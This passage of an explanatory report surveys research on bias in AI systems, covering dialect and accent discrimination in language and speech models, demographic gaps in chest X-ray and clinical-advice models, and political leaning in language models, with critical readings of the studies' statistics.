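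Tests on German show that dialect can change a model's answers too. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. They showed ten models a pair of writers and asked, for example, which one should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. On education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotyped choice in about 95% of decisions (a score of 0.91, where 0 means half the time and +1 means always).

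That figure overstates how often a real applicant would lose out. The models had to assign one writer to each job and had no other information about either person, so even a slight preference could decide every case. But odd spelling does not fully explain the bias. In a related test where the models matched adjectives to writers, nearly all their stereotypes were stronger for dialect than for standard German in which the researchers had garbled about half the words.

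Where the difference was significant, naming the dialect in the prompt ("writes in Bavarian dialect") usually produced stronger stereotypes than showing a sample of it. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named race. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work concentrates on racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect, which would explain both results. Larger models were again more biased, reacting more strongly to dialect text in all 22 decision comparisons where model size made a significant difference.

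Dialect speakers can also get worse answers. In Yang's tests, models' accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 3.1 percentage points when the wording changed to African American Language. Typing errors and translations into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The gap appeared in every family of models tested, including GPT-5.5. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap.

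### How dialect text drops out of the training data

Part of the cause is what providers remove from the training text. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured what this blocklist removed.

| Variety of English, as labelled by a classifier | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
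| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Much of the text the blocklist removed was harmless. Only about 31% of a sample of the excluded pages fell into largely sexual groups, and others concerned medicine, law or same-sex marriage. A blocklist can't distinguish an insult from a word that a community uses among its own members.

Quality filters can also favour one group's writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested the kind of filter used on GPT-3's training data on US high school newspapers, and found that it gave higher scores to newspapers from schools in wealthier and more educated areas. Most newer filters are also more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English, as the comparison of 16 filters described earlier shows.

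Removing the blocklist would not bring back much dialect text. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.07% of C4's documents and only 0.11% of those in a version without the blocklist. The corpus used for Olmo 2's main training run has about 0.02%.

More dialect text could do harm if it mocks the people it imitates. Deas and colleagues estimate that over a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to reproduce. The estimate is shaky because the three annotators, all native speakers, hardly agreed on which texts were unsuitable or stereotyped. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that parodies of Black speech on the web are a source of models' prejudice against the dialect. A provider that wants better dialect data would do well to pay native speakers to write or select it.

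A scarcity of African American Language in training data would explain why it is harder for models to predict. In Yang's experiment, nine base models had an average loss 0.56 higher on it than on the same content in standard English. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so the standard English tokens were typically e<sup>0.56</sup>, or 1.75, times as probable.

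Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It breaks "buildin'" into several pieces but may keep "building" whole. Yang tested this by having models read text one character at a time, which treats both spellings alike. The accuracy gap between the dialects did not consistently shrink, so it seems to come mostly from what the models have learned.

Post-training does not reliably correct dialect prejudice. Many providers use a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Rejected Dialects* reports that reward models agreed with human preferences an average of four percentage points less often on African American Language than on mainstream English, and often scored the dialect lower. Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models, which tended to favour standard English in programming problems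 and the dialect in logic and planning, though both effects were small. Scores that favour different dialects depending on the topic are unlikely to remove a prejudice learned in pre-training.

All this evidence about causes is indirect, because none of these researchers trained two models that differed only in how much dialect text the filters let through. Nobody knows how much of the prejudice or the accuracy gap a better corpus would remove.

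### Speech recognition in Newcastle

Accent causes trouble one step earlier, when software turns speech into text. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken × 100

If someone says "I can't get up the stairs" and the software writes "I can get up the stairs", one of the six words is wrong, an error rate of 17%. This counts the same as a misspelt street name, even though it reverses what the person said.

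*A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) tested Rev AI, a commercial system, on recordings of 83 people from the Newcastle area. Rev AI was the best of four systems the researchers had tried on this kind of speech, but its average word error rate was still 32%.

They then examined more than 3,000 errors that came from the dialect, leaving out those caused by noise or overlapping speech. Most involved pronunciation, such as local vowels and glottal stops in place of "t". Local words and grammar caused others. There were more errors for men than for women, and more for the youngest and oldest speakers than for those in between.

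The age pattern may not hold elsewhere, since a 2025 comparison of 20 systems that Serditova and Tang cite found little consistent bias by age or gender. In Newcastle, the differences might reflect who speaks the broadest dialect. The 32% also doesn't measure the gap between accents, because noise contributed to that figure and the researchers did not give southern English speakers the same test. Other studies they cite do compare groups. One found higher error rates for speakers from northern England and Scotland than for southerners, and another found almost twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans.

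Newer models answer directly from audio, without a separate transcript. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two of them on spoken questions. The table shows the share of answers they got wrong, calculated from their accuracy.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Indian English | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 10.4% | 8.8% |
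| Mandarin-accented | 11.9% | 10.2% |

Both models perform far better than a 32% error rate might suggest, though a model can answer a question without recognising every word. Even so, speakers with a Mandarin accent received nearly twice as many wrong answers as those with a General American one. In an open speech model, a repair method from the same paper improved recognition for every group and narrowed the gap in word error rate between the best- and worst-recognised accents from 12.6 to 8.6 points.

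Models that process speech can score people differently because of their accents. According to *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), University of Washington researchers found that models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests, even when everyone read the same script. Scoring pronunciation might be reasonable in a test of spoken English, but not in interviews for most jobs.

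The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *VIBE* (2026) measured how far non-native accents changed the open-ended answers of 12 audio models on five tasks. DeSTA showed significant differences on all five tasks, and Gemini on none. But on one task Gemini had the second-highest bias score of the 12, so the test may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect.

### Police interviews, benefit calls and care visits

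Transcription errors matter most when the transcript becomes the record of what someone said. In a police interview, transcribing "can't" as "can" could damage an alibi, and the error may go unnoticed unless somebody replays the recording. Prejudice against the speaker's dialect can also do damage. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker who was giving an alibi to be less trustworthy and more criminal when the speaker used African American Language. A model that summarises the interview might show the same bias.

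A social worker can check the record of a care visit from memory, but someone phoning about a benefit may never see the transcript and so can't correct it. Newcastle's council relies on its supplier's figure of 98% transcription accuracy. Rev AI's error rate on local speech implies an accuracy of roughly 68%. The systems and recordings differ, so this doesn't show that the supplier's figure is wrong, but the council should find out how accurate the tool is for its own residents.

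Chatbots pose a similar risk when they are the only way to access a service. In Brock University's *research tackles ai bias against pidgin english* (2025), researcher Blessing Ogbuokiri warns that speakers of Pidgin may be locked out of medical chatbots and other vital services.

People can partly protect themselves by asking a model to rewrite their text in standard English first, but the rewrite may remove more than the dialect. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English in which models erased about 10% of the features that marked a text's cultural origin, such as idioms and polite formulas. The rate ranged from 3.5% for one model to 20.5% for another. This is mainly a representational harm in a work email, but a rewrite could also change the facts in a witness statement or a description of symptoms.

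Orji recommends that organisations test a model on their users' dialects before deploying it. This takes more work than swapping "Mr" for "Mrs", because a program that converts standard English into dialect by rule may produce sentences that no native speaker would say. A council would need local people to reword a few hundred real requests. It would also need recordings of residents, with accurate transcripts to check the software's transcripts against. In Newcastle, the recordings should include many older men.

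## Chest X-rays and clinical advice

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) notes that radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Image models often can, so a model could treat racial groups differently because of something in the image that no doctor checking its work would notice.

### Features from a pre-trained model

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared a foundation model for chest X-rays with a model built only to detect disease in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. The foundation model's developers pre-trained it on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. It turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, called features, and a hospital trains a small classifier on those features to detect a disease. The other model, a DenseNet, was also first trained on ordinary photographs, but its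 developers then trained the whole model on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford in California.

The researchers first checked whether the features differed by sex and race. They took 3,000 patients, a third of them Asian, a third Black and a third White, after balancing the test data for age and disease. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. The first three directions mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones. For each direction, the researchers measured how differently two groups were spread along it:

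D = largest value of |F<sub>A</sub>(x) − F<sub>B</sub>(x)|

Here F<sub>A</sub>(x) is the share of group A at or below position x, so D is zero if the two groups are spread identically. Comparing women with men, and each pair of racial groups, along three directions gives 12 tests. The groups differed significantly in 10 tests with the foundation model's features and in 4 with the DenseNet's.

The researchers then measured how well each model detected disease in each group, using Youden's J, which is the share of sick patients the model flags (its sensitivity) minus the share of healthy patients it flags (its false-alarm rate). With the foundation model, J for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For example, if the model finds 80% of sick patients on average with a false-alarm rate of 20%, J is 0.60. An 11% drop brings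 J to 0.53, so the model would find about 73% of sick Black patients at the same false-alarm rate. For recognising X-rays with no disease, the foundation model's J was about 7% lower for women. The DenseNet had much smaller gaps and was more accurate overall.

This comparison favoured the DenseNet, because its developers had trained every layer on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the test images. The foundation model's weights stayed frozen because its developers had not released the model and only let outsiders send in images and receive features. Glocker and colleagues accept that freezing may explain part of the gap. The experiment therefore can't show whether foundation models in general are less fair than specialised ones.

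It also can't show that the differences in the features caused the differences in performance, and later work casts doubt on that link. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a team that again included Glocker trained three kinds of classifier on frozen features from another model, Rad-DINO. The most elaborate classifier was the most accurate for all eight diagnostic labels, but it narrowed the gaps between groups for some labels and widened them for others. The gaps were largest when the researchers used only Rad-DINO's early layers, which contained the least information about race. A hospital therefore can't judge a model's fairness by how much information about race its features contain.

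### Sick patients declared healthy

The most dangerous error for a screening tool is underdiagnosis, or labeling a sick patient healthy. In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that conventional X-ray models made this error more often in groups including women, younger patients and Black patients.

Newer models learn from radiologists' written reports instead of disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero checks for pneumonia by comparing an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picking the closer match.

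On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a much larger collection from a Boston hospital, it wrongly classified women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients, and the rates were even higher for Black women.

The comparison with radiologists is less certain than the Boston results. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a set of 666 with the same mix would include about 36. Few of those would show any particular disease, so one more missed diagnosis could change the gap by several percentage points.

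Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. A hospital therefore can't assume that either type will be fairer on its own patients.

CheXzero wrongly labeled some groups healthy more often than others, and it wrongly labeled those same groups sick less often. This suggests that the model may distinguish sick patients from healthy ones about equally well in every group but give some groups lower scores overall.

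### One threshold for everyone

A model gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital flags every patient whose score is above a threshold. The table uses invented scores to show what happens if one group's scores are all 15 points lower.

| | Healthy patients' scores | Sick patients' scores | Result with a threshold of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20, 48 | 50, 70 | Both sick patients found, one false alarm |
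| Group B | 5, 33 | 35, 55 | One sick patient missed, no false alarms |

Within each group, the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. Lowering group B's threshold to 30 would give both groups the same results. If the model had ranked group B's patients in the wrong order, no threshold could fix that.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested which of these problems X-ray models have. They trained 117 classifiers, one for each pairing of 13 findings (such as pneumonia) with nine public image models. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

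| Differences between racial groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant gap in ranking | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap, in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers typically raised a false alarm for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. They found the disease in 50% of sick Hispanic patients, compared with 70% of sick White patients. The evidence on missed disease is weaker, because no classifier had a significant racial gap in sensitivity within either hospital.

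The ranking result is also less certain than it seems, because real differences in ranking could have gone undetected. In Boston, the typical gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests.

When the researchers combined patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant racial gap in ranking. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of this gap may have been a difference between hospitals. Anyone testing a model on pooled data could mistake a hospital difference for a racial one.

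### Changing the pre-training data

Lotfinia and colleagues also pre-trained 22 image models of their own on Boston X-rays. They trained some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. Others learned from X-rays paired with reports, and for these the researchers either removed words for the patient's race, sex and age from the reports or added a sentence stating these details. They also tested a model with random weights.

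| Pre-training | Median racial gap, in false alarms per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Boston X-rays in their usual proportions | 8.9 |
| Equal numbers from each racial category | 9.6 |
| Reports without race, sex and age | 9.2 |
| Reports with race, sex and age added | 10.2 |
| None (random weights) | 9.3 |

Balancing the data did not reduce the gap. The gap was about as large with random weights, so pre-training is unlikely to be its main cause. It more probably comes from the X-rays, the disease labels or the classifier's training. In an earlier experiment, a text model without pre-training similarly picked up gender bias from biographies. However, all 22 models had started from a general image model, so the researchers varied only the medical stage of pre-training. They also did not retrain the image models for a particular disease, which might have changed the gaps.

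### The same emergency with a different label

Tests of written clinical advice usually state the patient's background outright. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real, and that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

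An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of some of these shifts. It used 500 invented cases with 23 labels and compared each answer with the one for the same patient without a label. The percentages in the table are changes in a model's average score.

| Question | Models with a significant shift | Example |
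|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the case? | 2 of 9 | Homeless patients, +3.0% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Which further tests are needed? | 4 of 9 | High-income patients, +7.4% (Qwen 2 72B) |
| What level of treatment? | 7 of 9 | Homeless patients, +13.6% (Phi-3.5-mini) |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | Homeless patients, +73.3% (GPT-4o) |

Omar and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. With 23 labels and nine models, each question involves 207 comparisons, and about ten would meet that threshold by chance. The urgency results could well be due to chance, which would fit the lack of clear triage gaps in the synthetic tests described earlier. The mental health results are too large and widespread to be explained by chance.

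Part of the effect may come from including any label at all. A doctor would rarely write "bisexual" in the notes on a sprained ankle, so a model may treat the word as relevant to the case. Comparing "bisexual" with "heterosexual", instead of with no label, would show how much of the shift comes from the particular group.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 and found no improvement. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

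### Nursing plans and a review of 24 studies

Bias in a longer text is harder to classify as an advantage or a disadvantage. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined nursing plans that GPT-4 wrote for one scene, in which a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence in 96 combinations and collected 100 plans for each.

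Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety and risk control. Two experienced nurses who rated 500 of the plans also scored women's plans 0.34 points lower for safety on a five-point scale. The results for income were mixed. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, but the nurses rated them as more complete than plans for middle-income patients. These estimates are precise because the study used 9,600 plans, but they apply only to this one scene.

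*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese language models, found that the models showed different degrees of bias on the same task and that Qwen suggested that women need less pain medication.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 (92%) that found bias. Their summary lists at least three that found no significant bias, so the count should be at most 21, or 88%. They also warn that researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no bias. If ten such studies remained unpublished, the share would be 21 of 34, or 62%.

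Neither percentage is the chance that a given hospital's tool is biased, because the review also includes studies of recommendation letters and advice to students, and it counts a study as finding bias however small the gap.

### When a group difference is good medicine

Sex, age and ancestry can change how likely a disease is or how well a treatment works, so a doctor sometimes has a good reason to treat patients differently because of them. A bank has no good reason to do so when two loan applications are identical except that one applicant is a woman. A counterfactual test shows that a model responds to such an attribute, but not whether it should.

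Age and chest pain are an example of a relevant difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a heart attack causes 10% of such cases at age 75 and 1% at age 30. Both patients have a test result that is six times as common in people having a heart attack as in others. The odds of a heart attack are then

odds after the test = odds before the test × 6

The older patient's odds are 1/9 × 6, or 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. The younger patient's are 1/99 × 6, or 0.06, which is about 6%. A model that sends the older patient to hospital first is responding to a real difference in risk. The review by Omar and colleagues reports that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people and lists this as age bias. Depending on the symptoms, those recommendations may have been correct.

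Income, for example, is irrelevant to whether a patient needs a CT scan. If two patients have the same abdominal pain and examination results, a higher salary does not make a scan more useful. To the extent that poorer people are in worse health, they should if anything get more tests, but the models recommended the opposite.

Many cases fall in between, where the size of the difference matters. Omar and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ people report poorer health on average, which might justify somewhat more screening. It would not justify recommending mental health assessments six to seven times as often as necessary, which is the rate AIM Research gives for the published study.

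Even a relevant difference between groups can lead a model to harm individuals. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026) describes a model that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. The disease was rarer in younger patients, and the model's sensitivity was 46 percentage points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. The model also raised fewer false alarms in the younger group. Flagging a disease less often where it is rarer is reasonable, but the model was much more likely to miss a sick 30-year-old than a sick 70-year-old.

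Race is harder to interpret than age. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with West African ancestry, so a model may be right to suggest it sooner for a Black patient with matching symptoms. But a difference in disease rates between racial groups at one hospital may reflect poverty, or which patients can afford to go there. A model that treats that difference as biological may be wrong about patients elsewhere.

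### What a hospital can change

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that a hospital that finds a racial gap in an X-ray tool check the threshold first, because changing it requires no retraining, but they did not test whether this works. Lowering the threshold for young Hispanic patients in Boston would find more disease but also cause more false alarms, so doctors would have to decide how many extra scans they would accept to find one more case. Setting thresholds by race also requires reliable records of race and a decision that using race is acceptable. An alternative, setting thresholds by the angle of the X-ray, reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis in earlier work that Lotfinia and colleagues cite.

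Small groups make thresholds hard to set. If a tool finds 80% of sick patients in a group and the hospital has *n* such patients to test it on, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

This is 16 percentage points with 25 sick patients and 4 with 400. A small hospital would often need to pool its results with those of other hospitals, but still compare racial groups within each hospital.

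Changing a classifier's threshold can't correct poor ranking. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 classifiers ranked X-rays significantly more accurately for some age groups than for others, and closing those gaps requires a better classifier or a better image model. If the provider releases the weights, the hospital can retrain the whole model on local X-rays, which may override some of its original bias, as it did in earlier experiments with photographs. If the provider supplies only features, the hospital can train its own classifier but can't recover details that the features leave out.

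A language model that gives written advice usually has no threshold to adjust, but the hospital controls what goes into the prompt. The hospital can leave out a patient's income when asking which scan to order, and include their housing situation when planning their discharge. Telling the model to avoid bias is less reliable. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases.

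A hospital can't assume the supplier has done these tests. The 2025 review cites a survey of AI decision-support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which none included an evaluation of bias between patient groups.

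## Political leaning, content moderation and US government purchasing

A hospital can check an X-ray model's answer against later scans and tests. A social network that uses a model to find hateful posts can't check its answers this way, because people disagree about what is hateful, often along political lines. If the model has a political leaning (a consistent tilt towards one side's positions), that could affect which posts the network removes. The US government is also concerned about political leaning because it buys language models for its staff and for public services, and since 2025 it has used its contracts to demand neutral models.

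### From partisan text to a hate-speech detector

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced political leaning from training text to finished detectors. They measured it with the political compass test, a public questionnaire of 62 statements, such as one that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. Answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and give two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative.

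RoBERTa, the small model used in several earlier experiments, only fills in missing words. The researchers therefore showed it each statement, followed by "I … with this statement", and looked at the ten most probable words for the gap. For example, if words like "agree" had a total probability of 0.5 and words like "disagree" 0.1, the difference of 0.4 would exceed their threshold of 0.3 and count as strong agreement.

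They then continued RoBERTa's pre-training on six collections of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit forums. Before training, they removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so they could study the effect of ordinary political writing. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

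Finally, they fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four of the partisan versions on the same labelled posts to detect hate speech. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful posts that a detector flags and the share of other posts that it does not flag. Each of the last three columns gives the detectors' scores on hate speech against one group.

| Extra pre-training text | Balanced accuracy overall | Against Black people | Against White people | Against men |
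|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The original RoBERTa scored 88.74, and the best and worst partisan versions were 0.44 points apart. But the right-leaning Reddit version scored 1.8 points lower than the left-leaning one at detecting hate against Black people, and 1.7 points higher at detecting hate against White people. If these scores are accuracy percentages, the right-leaning version made 18 more mistakes per 1,000 posts in the first category. A platform that compared only overall accuracy would miss these differences.

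Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and White people. The results for men don't fit this conclusion, because the two left-leaning models detected hate against men slightly better on average than the two right-leaning ones. The model trained on right-leaning news did best, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst. The scores for single groups have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

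All four detectors scored higher on hate against Black people than on hate against White people, with gaps ranging from 4.7 points with left-leaning Reddit to 1.2 with right-leaning Reddit. The gap probably comes from the original RoBERTa and the labelled posts, which all four shared. This fits the earlier finding that plentiful task data limits the effect of the source model's bias.

Political text had a larger effect on detecting misinformation. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.80 for the original model to 86.01 for the right-leaning Reddit version. Left-leaning detectors were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, while right-leaning detectors did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices, and both right-leaning versions accepted one quoting Donald Trump on crime.

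Combining the partisan models raised balanced accuracy on hate speech to 90.21. The gain may not come from the mix of viewpoints, because combining several models often helps even when they share a political leaning, and the researchers compared the combination only with single models. They advise against simply filtering political opinions out of the training text, because that could amount to censorship.

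Platforms can now prompt much larger models instead of fine-tuning RoBERTa. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave newer models political roles, such as left-wing libertarian, and had them detect hate speech. The role affected the results less than the model's size or the group under attack did, and a role's position on the political compass did not reliably predict the resulting bias. A role given in a prompt may work differently from a leaning acquired in training, so these findings don't contradict the earlier result.

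### Problems with questionnaires

Debevc and colleagues also examined the compass test itself by giving it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the language, the instructions and the answer format, so a score from a single version of the test is unreliable.

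The test's scoring formula is secret, so the researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and worked out the formula from the results. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Random answers score zero on average, so a weak model whose answers don't depend on the statements can look centrist.

A single set of random answers can still score some way from zero, because the economic score under random answering has a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The economic scores of the 14 models that Feng and colleagues tested were on average 0.87 points from zero, so many of them may mean little. The models' social scores averaged 2.97 points from zero, well above the 1.2 points that random answers would typically produce.

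A more basic objection is that people rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) questions whether tests designed for people are valid for models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing a finding by the researcher David Rozado that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show how a model will handle ordinary requests, such as summarising an immigration bill.

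Readers' reactions to a model's writing are closer to real use. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in language models' writing on contentious topics. Many of the models could produce more neutral answers when prompted, and more users trusted those answers. Readers can misjudge slant, but the agreement between Republicans and Democrats makes their complaint harder to dismiss as partisan.

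### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for the same reason and uses open questions instead. Its test covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and that angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

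OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a form of counterfactual test in which a model receives 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican one. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides equally well.

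| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The ranking depends partly on the set-up. Anthropic ran Grok, Llama and its own models with their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. It notes that these prompts can noticeably affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, which could favour Anthropic's models, although GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness judgements 92% of the time.

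In both tests, the developer set the standard for a balanced answer and also trains its models towards it. OpenAI wrote the reference answers, and Anthropic has rewarded its models since 2024 for traits such as avoiding strong partisan stances. A good score shows that this training works on questions like those in the test, but it is weaker evidence about bias in a benefits chatbot or a hate-speech detector. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

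### Where the leaning comes from

A common explanation for the leftward tilt is that the people who rate answers during post-training tend to be liberal. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training text instead. They used language models to label samples from the training data of Olmo 3 and two older model families as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The table gives the results for Olmo 3.

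| Training stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pre-training on selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was greatest in post-training. The researchers also compared the positions in the text with the models' own on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the text's position is

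(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

Seventy documents in favour and 30 against give a score of 0.4. To measure the models' positions, the researchers collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting advice tools. The positions in the documents and those of the models had a correlation of 0.88, and this link was already present in most of the base models.

This suggests that much of the leaning comes from pre-training but doesn't prove it. A researcher would need corpora with different politics to show that different text would have changed the models' positions, and the positions in these corpora were very similar. Feng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause because only the added text differed, though it used a much smaller model.

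Post-training seems to matter more for attitudes towards countries. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from seven developers. For six of the seven, post-training shifted answers in favour of the developer's country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral. The language of the prompt could amplify the effect. These results are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues, because favouring a country is different from holding a left-wing view of welfare.

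Reward models may carry bias from pre-training into fine-tuning. A developer usually builds a reward model from a pre-trained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concludes that some of the bias in the reward model's scores comes from that language model. A provider that hired a politically balanced group of raters could therefore still end up with a politically biased reward model.

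### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order covers only language models that federal agencies buy, and accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. Its text, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles:

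1. **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

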